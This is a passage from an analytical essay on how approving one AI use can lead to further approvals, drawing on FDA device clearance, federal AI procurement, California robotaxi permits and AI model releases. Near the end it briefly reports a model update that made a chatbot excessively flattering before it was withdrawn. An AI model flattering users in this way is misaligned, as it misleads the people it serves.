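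The two results may differ because many people already expected the ruling, so any effect on their opinions could have come earlier. Tankard also notes, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Supreme Court Ruling on Gay Marriage Changed Perception of Norms*, that other beliefs, such as religious ones, help keep personal opinions from changing. This makes same-sex marriage a hard test for Volokh's theory, which predicts the most change where people have no settled opinion. A ruling on how often a doctor must review an AI's prescriptions might influence people's opinions more.

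Official decisions can also make people think public opinion is moving in the opposite direction. When someone leaked the Supreme Court's draft decision ending the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, Paluck's group was already following about 3,000 people. Their own views on abortion stayed the same, but they came to think that more Americans supported legal abortion. This shift was half as large as the one after the marriage ruling. The researchers suspect that people judge public opinion more by how others react, such as by celebrating or protesting, than by the ruling itself. After the ruling became official, people did change their views about whether the Constitution protected abortion. They apparently accepted the Court's authority on the law without letting its decision change their own views on abortion.

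A larger study found that attitudes changed too. McGill University's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in the U.S* (2019) describes how Eugene Ofosu, Eric Hehman and colleagues tracked anti-gay bias over 12 years, using tests that about a million people took on a website. In states that legalised same-sex marriage themselves, bias then fell about twice as fast as before. But in the 15 states that had not done so before the federal ruling, it rose immediately afterwards. People may accept a decision from their own state more readily than the same decision from the federal government. States may also have legalised same-sex marriage when local attitudes were already about to improve, and Hehman accepts that laws and attitudes may influence each other.

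The evidence on backlash is mixed. In *Homonegative attitudes after Obergefell v. Hodges*, Turnbull-Dugarte (2020) reports that Israelis became more hostile to homosexuality after hearing about the American ruling, but Bishin and colleagues found no such reaction to gay-rights gains in the United States.

In all these studies of real rulings, news coverage, campaigns and celebrations were influencing people at the same time. *Law and Norms* (Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger, 2021) avoided this problem by asking people about nearly identical acts on either side of a legal line, such as driving with slightly less or slightly more alcohol in the blood than the law allows. Participants were paid to judge what others would find acceptable, not to give their own opinions. Acceptability dropped sharply at the legal line for sex with minors, selling them alcohol and carrying undeclared cash into a country.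 It dropped little or not at all for drink driving and speeding. Arbitrary lines with no basis in law had no such effect. A 2023 version of the paper reports results from 7,000 people in Britain, the United States and China.

This is good evidence that law can shape norms, but it doesn't particularly support the slippery slope. If people judge acts just beyond a legal line much more harshly than acts just inside it, approving A may make B look worse by comparison. Lane and colleagues explain the harsher judgment by what breaking a clear law reveals about someone's character, even when the act does no extra harm. In their model, people learn nothing from the law about how harmful an act is, so approving A would give them no new reason to approve of B.

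### From a norm to a vote

For B to gain votes in this way, approval of A has to change people's views on B, a different proposal. The nearest evidence is a review, *Perceived psychosocial impacts of legalized same-sex marriage*, which found that research generally links legal same-sex marriage with more public support for the rights of sexual minorities as a whole. That could include support for later laws. But more tolerant attitudes could have produced both the marriage laws and the wider support, so this evidence is weaker than the experiments on perceived norms.

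A change in what people think others believe can still affect decisions. Someone who thinks their neighbours all accept AI prescribing may not object at a public hearing, even if their private doubts haven't changed. Legislators may decide that they would lose votes by opposing it, an effect close to what Volokh calls political momentum. People have less reason to go along with their neighbours in a secret ballot. A small effect could be enough to pass B if it already has 49% support, but if B has 35%, approval of A would have to persuade many people who don't want B.

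Researchers could test this directly by telling a random half of their participants that a regulator has approved AI for renewing prescriptions, then asking everyone whether AI should issue first-time prescriptions. They should also ask why people think the regulator approved the renewals, since Volokh's theory depends on the answer. The studies of medical AI described above asked about the approved product itself. The people in *Public Expectations for Food and Drug Administration Approval* who were comfortable with AI wanted more oversight, and patients who are happy to use one approved device may insist that the next one go through the same process. If they do, A increases their trust in the regulator, and B benefits only if the regulator approves it too.

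### When B starts to look moderate

A may also make B more acceptable by changing what people compare it with. Suppose a country has no ban on handguns (0), and legislators are considering a ban on small, cheap handguns (A) or on all handguns (B). B is then the most extreme option. Once A is law, people may stop considering 0 and start discussing a ban on all firearms (C), which would make B the middle option. People often prefer a middle option, a tendency called the compromise effect.

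Volokh's evidence is an experiment by the psychologists Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky. When people chose between two cameras, half took the more expensive one. When the experimenters added a third, still more expensive model, 57% chose what was now the middle camera, a rise of only seven points, while 22% chose the cheapest and 21% the most expensive. Volokh's 2002 draft mistakenly says that 72% chose the middle camera, which is its share among people who chose one of the original two. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Attitude-Altering Slippery Slope and Extremeness Aversion Behavioral Effects, Plus …* correctly says that the middle camera beat the cheapest by more than two and a half to one.

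The final vote on a policy is often between A and B, with C not on offer. An earlier experiment by Simonson suggests that C could still increase support for B. When people chose between two calculator batteries, 43% took the one that lasted longer but was more likely to corrode. The share rose to 60% when people also saw a third battery that lasted even longer and was even more likely to corrode, although they couldn't choose it. Proposing a ban on all firearms, even with no chance of passing it, might make a handgun ban look reasonable. Experiments with mock juries have also found a compromise effect, in which an option becomes more popular when it is the middle one, in legal decisions.

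But campaigners can propose C without waiting for A, and opponents can keep 0 under discussion by demanding repeal. A makes a difference only if it changes which options people consider. Utah set out all three stages of its acne pilot together, so the middle stage could have looked like a compromise from the start.

### Credit for improvements that A did not cause

People should sometimes change their minds after trying A. Volokh gives the example of someone who opposes a broad market in human organs but might reconsider if a limited one worked well. Someone who doubts their own opposition to B, and expects to be persuaded by the same evidence as everyone else, can reasonably support A as an experiment. But people can misread the result. In what Volokh calls the erroneous-evaluation slippery slope, something improves after A for other reasons, people credit A, and they support B because they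 want further improvement.

The Brady Act, which required background checks on many American gun buyers, shows how people could support B whether they think A succeeded or failed. Its supporters pointed to falling gun crime and more than 500,000 blocked purchases. Opponents replied that crime was falling for other reasons and that blocked buyers could turn to the black market. Six years after the law passed, two criminologists who favoured gun control found no measurable reduction in overall handgun homicides or suicides. Yet they seemed to want the checks extended to private sales, which they saw as a loophole.

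Volokh suggests asking whether something else could produce the benefits, whether the measurements leave out drawbacks, whether the evaluators are impartial and competent, and whether people have misjudged similar policies before. Utah has published the tests its acne pilot must pass, so people can ask these questions before the results are in. If nobody is seriously harmed in the first stage, that may be partly because the two physicians who approve each prescription caught the AI's mistakes, but in the next stage the AI prescribes without waiting for their approval.

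The pilot also has few patients, so it could miss a rare but serious danger. If 3% of patients would suffer a serious adverse event, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none among the first 100. With the 500 patients allowed in the second stage, there would be the same chance of missing an event that affects about 0.6% of patients.

The requirement of 95% agreement with physicians is a better test of the AI itself, but physicians who see the AI's recommendation first may be inclined to accept it. The requirement also treats a trivial disagreement about a cream the same as a dangerous prescription. An improvement in most patients' skin would not mean much unless similar patients who saw ordinary doctors did worse. The officials who decide whether to move to the next stage run a scheme meant to let such products in, so they have some reason to hope for success. But one widely reported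 bad reaction could make the AI look worse than it is, because nobody reports on the patients who were saved a trip to the doctor.

The Volokh Conspiracy advises opponents of B to bargain for a sound evaluation while A is still under debate, when they have more power to insist on one. In Utah, opponents could have asked that physicians write down their own prescription before seeing the AI's, and that someone outside both the company and the state's scheme judge how serious each disagreement was.

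## Does the first step make the next one cheaper?

A first approval (A) can lead to a second (B) by making B cheaper, even if A changes no one's opinion of AI. In Volokh's example, the cameras already on the streets made the next step cheaper.

### What A can supply

The Volokh Conspiracy suggests asking whether the first step gives the government information, tools, experience or legal power that would make the next step easier. A gun register gives it information and legal power, while street cameras give it tools.

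To show how experience with one policy can affect the next, Volokh imagines a small programme that pays for some children to attend private schools (A) and a later one open to every child (B). Some people oppose B because they don't want taxes to fund religious schools. Others like the idea but expect the government to run it badly. If officials learn from A which schools to admit and how to supervise them, the second group may worry less and B may pass, even if nobody who objected on principle has changed their mind. But if A fails, it could count against B by confirming the second group's doubts.

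The mechanism also works without a precedent. A judge can rely on a gun register to issue a search warrant under ordinary search law, without believing that registration justifies confiscation.

### Approvals that come sooner and approvals that would have failed

AI also gets cheaper and better by itself, so a fall in the cost of B may have little to do with A. Suppose decision-makers approve B once its benefit exceeds its cost. Then they approve it when

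benefit of B > c − s − t

where c is what B would cost today without A, s is the saving from A, and t is the saving from better technology and anything else that would have happened anyway. A makes a difference only while B is worth its cost with s but not without it.

For example, suppose B has a benefit of 6 and a cost of 10, A cuts that cost by 3, and better technology cuts it by another 1 each year. The cost falls to 6, matching the benefit, after one year with A and after four years without it, so A brings B forward by three years. But if technology can never cut the cost by more than 2 in total, the cost without A never falls below 8, and B passes only because of A. Someone who fears B has more reason to oppose A in the second case, although a three-year delay may also matter if safeguards need that time to catch up.

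### How one medical device helps the next

American law on medical devices has this kind of saving built into it. The FDA sorts devices into three classes by the amount of regulation they need. A new device starts in Class III, the strictest, where the maker typically has to prove independently that it is safe and effective. Most AI devices avoid this through a procedure named 510(k), after a section of the statute. FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014) describes how it works:

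1. The manufacturer chooses a "predicate", a similar device that is already legally on the market, and applies at least 90 days before it plans to start selling the new one.
2. The FDA checks that the two devices have the same intended use. Treating a different disease or group of patients does not necessarily count as a new use.
3. The FDA compares the technology. If there is a significant difference, it must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the manufacturer must show that the new device is as safe and effective as one already on the market.
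4. If the device passes, the FDA declares it "substantially equivalent" and puts it in the same class as the predicate. Another manufacturer can then use it as a predicate.
5. If the intended use is new or the technology raises different questions, the device stays in Class III. The manufacturer can seek full approval or, if the device is eligible, make a "De Novo" request for the FDA to create a new category in a lower class.

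The manufacturer saves money because the FDA relies partly on its earlier finding that the predicate was safe and effective. The maker of the first device in a category has to go through De Novo, but later makers can use 510(k), which FDA's *Medical Device De Novo Classification Process* (2021) calls the "less burdensome pathway". An earlier clearance therefore works like a precedent, except that the statute lets applicants rely on it whether or not anyone finds it persuasive.

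The FDA's list of AI devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026. According to IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI Medical Device Authorization Pathways*, 1,553 (96.2%) came through 510(k), 40 through De Novo and 21 through full approval. Kim (2026) argues that substantial equivalence does not suit neural networks because the FDA is using procedures designed for catheters and leg braces.

### What later devices save

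Reviews are faster when a device has a predicate. In *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) found that the median review for AI devices authorised in 2024 took 151 days through 510(k) and 372 through De Novo. But De Novo devices are new kinds of product, which would probably take longer to review anyway.

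Clinical trials can be a much larger expense. Innolitics' *The De Novo Pays the Toll* (2026) compares the number of people that manufacturers enrolled in successive trials. Innolitics is a consultancy that helps companies obtain FDA clearance, so it has a reason to emphasise the savings, but its comparison also includes categories where enrolment rose.

| Type of device | First device | Later devices | Later updates |
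|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting diabetic eye disease | 900 | 655 and 531 | No new patients |
| Helping to diagnose autism | 425 | 500 | No new patients |
| Guiding heart ultrasound scans | 240 | 240 and 240 | No new patients |
| Finding polyps during a colonoscopy | 263 | 1,359, 841 and 950 | |
| Detecting sleep apnoea with a wearable device | 620 | 1,499 | |

The zeros in the last column are for updates to products the FDA had already cleared. Manufacturers mostly reanalysed data from their own earlier trials, so A had supplied information they could reuse. New competitors saved much less. In eye disease they enrolled 27% and 41% fewer patients than the first manufacturer, while in autism and colonoscopy they enrolled more. Innolitics attributes the larger colonoscopy trials to manufacturers having to show that their devices help doctors find more polyps, as they claim.

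Better AI can also make trials smaller, and it makes software cheaper to build. Neither saving depends on an earlier clearance. Suppose a manufacturer must show that its device detects more than 85% of cases. With conventional statistical settings, showing this reliably would take a trial with roughly 1,050 sick patients if the device's true detection rate is 88%, but only about 80 if it is 95%. Trials could therefore shrink even if the FDA kept the same standard. The software costs less to build because modern general-purpose models need little training for each new task, as the radiologists' society RSNA has pointed out.

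### How far the chains drift

Under 510(k), each device needs to resemble only its own predicate, so the FDA can end up like Rizzo and Whitman's court, which compares each new case with the latest one instead of the original. *Left to Their Own Devices* calls the result "predicate creep" and gives an example of three products that all use a computer program to compare samples. A 1995 test for illegal drugs was the predicate for 2005 software that helps diagnose autoimmune disorders, and that software was the predicate for a 2008 test that identifies where a tumour started.

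AI devices also drift from their predicates, the earlier devices they are compared with to get clearance. Innolitics' *How Far Can a 510(k) Predicate Stretch?* (2026) found that at least 85 of 1,267 AI clearances relied on a predicate for a different part of the body. For example, software that flags urgent head scans became the predicate for software that looks for rib fractures. At least 34 devices moved to a different setting, often from a clinic to the home, and an app that reads urine test strips with a phone camera had a desktop laboratory analyser as its predicate. *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (2023), a review of devices cleared from 2019 to 2021, found that the AI's task often changed along chains of predicates in radiology. The review described this as a safety concern but found only a few recalls that might have involved the AI.

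But the FDA usually wanted to see how well the software in these devices worked on the new part of the body, according to Innolitics. One manufacturer that added a handheld camera to its eye-disease system had to test it on 679 new patients, more than in its original trial.

Greater autonomy was also harder to obtain than a move to a new organ. The first device to work at a new level of autonomy generally had to go through De Novo, as the first system to diagnose eye disease by itself did in 2018. Once the FDA has created a category for such a device, later ones like it can go through 510(k). The 510(k) route therefore does more to spread a level of autonomy that the FDA has already accepted than to allow a higher one. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), by June 2026 the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device based on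 generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. Clearing more than a thousand other AI devices had apparently not made that step easy.

Many chains don't begin with AI. Almarie and colleagues found that 50 of the 141 predicates for AI devices cleared in 2024 were conventional products. In those cases, A was a clearance that nobody would have thought of as a decision about AI, so even someone trying to resist every first step towards medical AI would probably have missed it.

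### Approving changes in advance

Manufacturers normally need another FDA review for a significant change to a medical device, which is awkward for software that they want to keep retraining. In 2022 Congress allowed them to submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes and how the manufacturer will test them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) gives the FDA's current advice.

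*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve under such a plan. Fibresolve helps diagnose a disease that scars the lungs. The new version had to meet the original's accuracy targets on patients whose data the developers had not used for training. Under the plan, the update needed no new application. That saving came from A, but any gain in accuracy came from the new model.

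The FDA approves the planned changes along with the original device, so there is no later decision for opponents to contest. This makes B easier, but also limits it to what the FDA has already considered. The danger is greater if a plan is vague. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* examined the public summaries of 34 devices with plans and found that none specified what drop in performance would trigger retraining, though the full plans may contain more detail.

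Few manufacturers use these plans so far. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found plans for only 43 of 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). Almarie and colleagues counted 28 among the 168 devices from 2024 alone, or 16.7%. The two counts are hard to reconcile, but the FDA's records may partly explain the difference, because its database and its device summaries disagreed about 9 of the 34 radiology devices. Use may also be growing, since the FDA cleared 22 of those 34 in 2025.

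### When experience counts against B

Harrison.ai supported a petition that would have gone much further. It asked the FDA to let manufacturers that already had a clearance sell certain new radiology AI products without review if they met conditions such as monitoring the products after sale. This was an explicit attempt to use A to make B cheaper. In *Closing the AI innovation gap*, the company argues that regulation, not technology, is the reason AI assists with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks in the United States.

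The FDA refused the exemption in April 2026, partly because of what it had learned from earlier applications. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the agency reviewed every device it had cleared under one radiology product code over several years. It had put all the applications on hold at some point, in each case partly because of problems with performance tests or results, even though many of the manufacturers already had a similar product on the market. The FDA concluded that a company's success with one device did not show that it could develop the next one properly.

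The refusal may not be final, because FDA's *CDRH New* (2026) lists another official notice, in September, about exempting these devices. But it shows that an agency can learn from A that B is riskier than it looks. Doctors and hospitals can learn the same thing from recalls. AHA's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that 60 of 950 AI devices had been involved in recalls by November 2024, and that about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The FDA still cleared hundreds more devices despite these recalls, so experience seems to have been a stronger barrier to removing review than to clearing new products.

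### Would the devices have reached patients anyway?

Without a suitable predicate, a manufacturer can still seek De Novo classification or full approval. For a large company with a good product, a predicate therefore mostly saves time and money. Apple tested its sleep apnoea feature on more than twice as many people as Samsung had, so Apple probably didn't depend on a cheap trial.

Predicates are more likely to be decisive for small companies and for products with few buyers, where the cost of a large trial could exceed any likely profit. They may also be decisive for devices that resemble their predicates but whose value would be hard to prove independently. When a product is too different from any existing predicate, Innolitics advises the company to get clearance for an intermediate device first and then use that device as the predicate. A company that follows this advice is deliberately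 using A to get B, though it might have been able to get B through De Novo at greater expense.

Researchers could investigate this by following manufacturers whose devices the FDA found not substantially equivalent. If most later succeeded through De Novo, predicates mainly make approvals faster. If most gave up, predicates probably allow many devices that would otherwise never reach patients, though some of those devices may have been bad. For now, the evidence supports a large saving for updates and a smaller, less consistent one for new competitors.

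### From government assistants to government agents

Government offices face similar costs when they adopt AI. A federal agency that wants its staff to use a chatbot (A) has to check the service's security, negotiate a contract and perhaps connect the chatbot to its records. If it later wants an AI agent that acts on those records without asking a person each time (B), it may be able to reuse much of this work.

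The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) assesses the security of cloud services so that agencies can share the results. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA) announced that FedRAMP would give priority to conversational AI. To qualify, a service had to be in demand within the government, be available through GSA's purchasing schedule and be able to meet the security requirements within two months of qualifying (GSA, 2025). ChatGPT Enterprise was the first service on the priority list, and FedRAMP noted demand for it from more than five large agencies. According to OpenAI (2026), ChatGPT Enterprise and the platform that lets agencies build OpenAI's models into their own software both received authorisation at the "Moderate" level in April 2026.

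The authorisation concerns the security of a service, whereas an FDA clearance is tied to an intended use. An agency that moves from drafting letters to sending them automatically may therefore be able to reuse much of the assessment, but it would still have to check what the agent is allowed to change.

A single purchasing agreement can cover both chatbots and agents from the start. MeriTalk reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had agreed to offer agencies discounts, and that Google's package already included AI agents. An agency that signed up for Google's chatbot would not need to negotiate a separate agreement for agents, but this is partly because the government bought access to both at once.

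A hypothetical example shows the difference between these savings and savings from better AI. Suppose an agent that updates benefit records is worth $4 million to an agency. Starting from nothing, the agency would spend $1.5 million on security and contracts, $2 million on connecting the records, and $1.5 million on testing and supervising the agent. It would decline, because the total is $5 million. If the agency had already covered all but $500,000 of the security, contract and connection costs when it set up a chatbot, the agent would cost only $2 million more and the agency would buy it. But if better AI cut testing and supervision to $400,000, the total would fall to $3.9 million, and the agent would be worth buying even without the chatbot.

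The chatbot would do little to reduce the harm from the agent's mistakes. An employee can correct the chatbot's bad draft before sending it, whereas an agent may stop someone's benefits before anyone notices the mistake. The agency could even decide against buying the agent after seeing records of the chatbot's errors. Agencies can also gain experience with a model before paying for the chatbot, since GSA's *AI in Action* (2025) describes a way to try models before buying them.

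Some of the savings come from changes to security reviews rather than from A or better AI. GSA also planned to drop the rule that an AI provider needs an agency to sponsor it before FedRAMP will consider it, and it linked its work to the White House's plan to increase the use of AI. FedRAMP (2025) was testing new requirements meant to make assessments easier for agencies to reuse. A government may buy chatbots, simplify security reviews and later buy agents because it wants more AI. That goal is then a common cause of all three steps, even though each purchase also makes the next one cheaper.

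An agency may also stop using a product after spending money on it. Anthropic had one of the discount agreements, but in 2026 the government ordered agencies to cut ties with the company. A judge later blocked the order. Agencies that had connected Claude to their records might have been able to reuse some of that work with another supplier. Past spending may therefore do more to keep agencies using AI in general than to keep them using any one company's product.

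These savings probably lead large agencies that already wanted AI to adopt agents months or a few years sooner. They could matter more to a small agency that could never have afforded its own security review. The official announcements show that authorisations and contracts have become easier to obtain, but not that any agency approved an agent because it already had a chatbot. Researchers could test this by comparing agencies that adopted chatbots early with similar ones that waited. If the late adopters soon approve the same kinds of agents, the chatbots only saved time, but if they are still refusing years later, the earlier spending may have determined whether agencies approved agents at all.

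## Do small steps escape scrutiny?

The savings from policy A make policy B more likely only if someone wants to adopt B and nobody stops them. Under small-change tolerance, nobody stops them because each step seems too minor to fight.

Volokh imagines a proposal to ban .50-calibre rifles. Few people own one, and nobody claims that the ban would do much to cut crime or weaken gun rights. Most people wouldn't care about it and would rather spend their limited time on bigger questions. Reporters also prefer large or new changes, so Volokh expects that it would be hard to interest them in the sixth or seventh step in a series.

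People who haven't studied a minor proposal may defer to politicians, newspapers or interest groups they usually trust. This can defeat a small change as easily as pass it, depending on which side those groups take. Others keep quiet because they don't want to look extreme or petty. Legislators also trade away small points to get what they want on other issues. All this favours a committed minority that campaigns on every step while a mildly opposed majority does nothing.

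People who let small steps pass would still dislike B if they examined it, unlike people whose attitudes A has changed. Pollsters could tell the two groups apart by describing the whole sequence to people who opposed it at the outset. Those who are now content with it have changed their attitudes, while those who are dismayed at how far things have gone probably weren't paying attention.

### When looking costs more than it saves

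Suppose a voter has to spend 5 units of effort to examine a proposal, and each of ten steps would leave the voter 3 units worse off if it passed. Even if examining a step were certain to stop it, the voter would spend 5 units to save 3. The voter therefore sensibly ignores all ten steps and ends up 30 units worse off when they pass.

If the legislature had to vote on all ten steps together, the voter could avoid a loss of 30 with 5 units of effort. But bundling works only if the bundle is easy enough to examine. If understanding it took 50 units, the voter would ignore the bundle too. Ten changes can go unnoticed in a thousand-page bill as easily as in ten separate bills.

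A cumulative review after the fifth step would also be worth the voter's effort. If the review could stop only the remaining steps, the voter would lose 20 instead of 30: 15 from the first five steps and 5 from the effort. If it could also undo the first five steps and restore the 15, the voter would lose only the 5.

More generally, a proposal is worth examining when

p × L > c

where L is the loss if it passes, p is the chance that examining it will prevent the loss, and c is the cost of examining it. For one voter among millions, p is so close to zero that self-interest wouldn't justify studying even the bundle. Volokh's answer is that many voters enjoy being informed and discussing politics with friends, and big issues give them more of this pleasure. The calculation fits a city transport department or a campaign group better, since its objections have a real chance of mattering.

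Economists call this kind of choice rational inattention. Christopher Sims, who developed the theory in a 2003 paper, treated attention as a limited capacity for taking in information, which people use where it helps them most. They can give a proposal some attention without studying it fully. On this theory, a small step should usually get less attention than a large one, but an accident or another warning sign should make people look harder. Someone who expects a series of steps also has reason to examine the first, because L then includes the later steps. Volokh's presumption against small changes rests on similar reasoning.

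Sometimes people make the steps small on purpose. The economist Thomas Schelling discussed these "salami tactics" in *Arms and Influence* (1966). In his example, a parent tells a child not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with bare feet in it, then stands up, then wades around, and before long the parent is calling to the child not to swim out of sight. The parent sees every move, but none seems bad enough to punish. Closer attention would not help the parent much, but a clear rule against getting wet feet might.

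Volokh quotes Barbara Fass, the mayor of Stockton, California, who supported a ban on assault rifles and told ABC News, "I think you have to do it a step at a time." But small steps can also be a sensible way to test something dangerous, and California has tried to introduce driverless taxis this way.

### California's robotaxis

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether and where robotaxis may drive, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether they may carry passengers. In 2018 the CPUC created pilot programmes in which companies could carry passengers, with or without a safety driver, but could not charge them. In November 2020 it set the rules for paid service.

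In early 2022, the robotaxi company Waymo got permission to charge for rides with a safety driver, as Hawkins reported in *Waymo to start charging money for its robotaxi rides in San Francisco*. That November, a CPUC permit let it carry passengers without a driver, at any hour and on roads with speed limits of up to 65 miles an hour, but it could not charge for those rides.

These early steps drew notice. San Francisco's transport agencies filed an *Application for Rehearing of Decision 20-11-046*, asking the CPUC to reconsider its 2020 rules. On August 10, 2023, after hours of public comment, the commissioners voted three to one to let Waymo and its rival Cruise charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco. Waymo had applied eight months earlier. San Francisco challenged Waymo's permit in court and lost, according to Perkins Coie's *CPUC Did Not Abuse its Discretion*.

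That October, another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit and dragged her. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 75 days after the vote, and accused the company of misrepresenting the safety of its technology. General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding its robotaxi work in December 2024.

For each later expansion, the DMV approved a larger area, and CPUC staff then checked whether Waymo's updated passenger safety plan met the 2020 rules.

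| Staff approval | What it added | Time since Waymo applied | Protests | Letters of support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Peninsula | 42 days | 5 | 81 |
| May 2025 | San José and more of the Peninsula | 54 days | 0 | 23 |
| August 2026 | San Diego, Sacramento and other areas, and a new vehicle | 198 days | 2 | 29 |

The San José extension passed without protest from any of the five organisations that had objected in 2024, although two of them were local governments on the Peninsula. Apathy may explain their silence, but they had also learned that objecting achieved little. The CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0002* (2024) records that four of them had asked for hearings. Staff refused because nobody had identified a disputed fact that a hearing could settle, and rejected many of the other objections as attempts to reopen the 2020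 decision. In June 2024, the commissioners upheld staff's approval.

San Diego's transit system got the same answer in 2026 when it raised fears that stalled robotaxis would block its trolleys and argued that cities should have a say in whether robotaxis operate on their streets. According to the CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), staff replied that the DMV was responsible for road safety and that local control was a question for a separate proceeding.

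A city could therefore read Waymo's entire application and still have no permitted ground for protest. The 2020 decision had reduced p, the chance that an objection would succeed, so even an attentive city might not object. Its silence would then be a legal effect of the first step, though in the written record it would look the same as apathy.

The staff did not become steadily less careful. Before approving the 2026 extension, they asked Waymo how it would keep children from riding alone and protect passengers during major disruptions. Their review took more than four times as long as in 2024. The press also remained interested. CBS News' *Waymo approved to start rides in Sacramento, San Diego* covered the approval, as did Engadget's *Waymo receives permission to offer rides in Sacramento and San Diego* (2026), which reported that Waymo could now operate in 18 counties.

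Smaller expansions needed no further vote. In October 2026, Waymo was adding nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five cities within a week (Lambert, 2026). Regulators had already let Waymo operate in all three of the Californian areas it was adding.

Freeways may be the best example of a step that escaped scrutiny. The March 2024 approval allowed paid driverless rides on them, although Waymo had tested its cars on San Francisco's freeways only with a safety driver, according to Axios' *Waymo receives approval to operate on San Francisco freeways* (2024). Waymo could decide when to start. The CPUC's summary of the five protests does not mention freeways. The same approval also covered Los Angeles, and the protesters concentrated on local control, data and the approval process.

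The CPUC had a chance to review the whole programme when it opened a new proceeding in August 2025. But the CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), which one commissioner proposed in September 2026, would make some later steps easier. For example, a company that had shown how it would protect passengers at one airport could attest that the same plan covered the next. Los Angeles's transport department wanted companies to show 30 days of fresh road experience before certain changes, such as adding freeways, but the proposal rejects this because established companies already have experience on the road. The proposal would also require more companies to publish where and when their cars may drive, which would make scrutiny easier.

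Two months later, the DMV banned Waymo from the state's freeways, effective November 11. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101, and another tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. Waymo said nobody was hurt at the construction site, and paused its freeway rides in other states too. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) notes that this was the second time in 2026 that the company had stopped freeway rides in California over safety. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the ban will last until Waymo fixes the problems. An extra 30 days of driving might not have revealed them, since a car can go a long time without encountering a closed lane.

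Legislators have also become stricter as robotaxis have spread. From 2028, a company can be fined up to $10,000 if its car blocks emergency crews for more than 30 minutes, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026). Overall, the robotaxi record gives only modest support to small-change tolerance. The first paid driverless permits were fiercely contested and the largest extension got a long review, but San José and the freeways got less attention than one might expect.

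### Minor releases of AI models

AI companies update their models much more often than California changes its robotaxi permits, and usually without a public filing that anyone can protest. When OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, it published no system card, the report on safety testing that usually accompanies its major models. The company said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model.

Later that month, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, which then powered ChatGPT, excessively flattering. Some expert testers had thought the model's behaviour seemed slightly off, but the other test results looked good, so OpenAI released the update. It expected people to find the change fairly subtle and did not announce it in advance. Users soon noticed, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Both cases suggest that companies take less care over releases they consider minor, but neither shows that one small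 release led to a more dangerous one.

Anthropic's 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of its models, included a form of cumulative review. It called for a full assessment when a model was notably more capable than the last one Anthropic had fully assessed, or when six months' worth of improvements had built up. Several small improvements could together trigger an assessment even if none would have alone. The policy relied on Anthropic to measure its own progress correctly.

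Users also widen an AI's permissions in small steps. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users of its coding agent let it work without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in over 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have stopped checking routine actions to watch for serious mistakes, which is close to what rational-inattention theory would predict.

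Researchers could check whether small releases escape scrutiny by recording how much testing, outside review and press coverage each new version of a model receives, and how much its abilities have changed. A minor update should get less of all three than a major one. Small-change tolerance would be a problem if ten minor updates together got less scrutiny than a single release that changed the model as much as all ten did.

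## Do AI deployments create a constituency for more?

An earlier step (A) may have changed who has a say in the next one (B), even if people examine each step carefully. Volokh calls this a political power slippery slope.

### How a majority can disappear

In Volokh's example, half of all voters own handguns. Of the owners, 80% oppose a total handgun ban (B), but only 25% of non-owners do, so the ban's opponents have 52.5% of the vote. The legislature then makes new buyers take a slow and costly safety course (A). Existing owners may not object, because the rule doesn't affect them. But as some of them die or move away, fewer new owners replace them, until owners are only 40% of voters. Opposition to the ban is now

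40% × 80% + 60% × 25% = 47%

and the ban can pass, although owners and non-owners each think what they thought before. More generally,

change in the vote = change in the group's share × gap between the two groups' views

In this example, owners are 55 percentage points more likely than non-owners to oppose the ban, so a ten-point fall in ownership reduces opposition by 5.5 points. Opponents lose their majority once owners make up less than about 45.5% of voters. Their position may weaken sooner if owners also give more money to the cause than non-owners do.

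The arithmetic assumes that people whom the course deters from buying a gun think like other non-owners. If they are gun enthusiasts who can't spare the time, 80% of them may still oppose the ban, and the vote stays at 52.5%. Volokh's slope therefore depends on gun ownership shaping opinion, at least in part. For the same reason, a poll showing that AI users like AI more than non-users do would not prove that gaining users creates more supporters.

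A can also create a lobby for B. Suppose Congress legalises marijuana but bans advertisements for it, and the Supreme Court upholds the ban. Congress could still lift the ban, and the legal industry could lobby it to do so. The industry would have money for campaigns, employees who share its interests, customers it could organise and the attention of legislators from marijuana-growing states. Volokh expects similar pressure from parents who receive a $4,000 school voucher and would like a larger one. A can also weaken the lobby against B. The Volokh Conspiracy notes that some people oppose restricting Social Security, the US public pension, to the poor because a smaller and poorer group would find it harder to defend.

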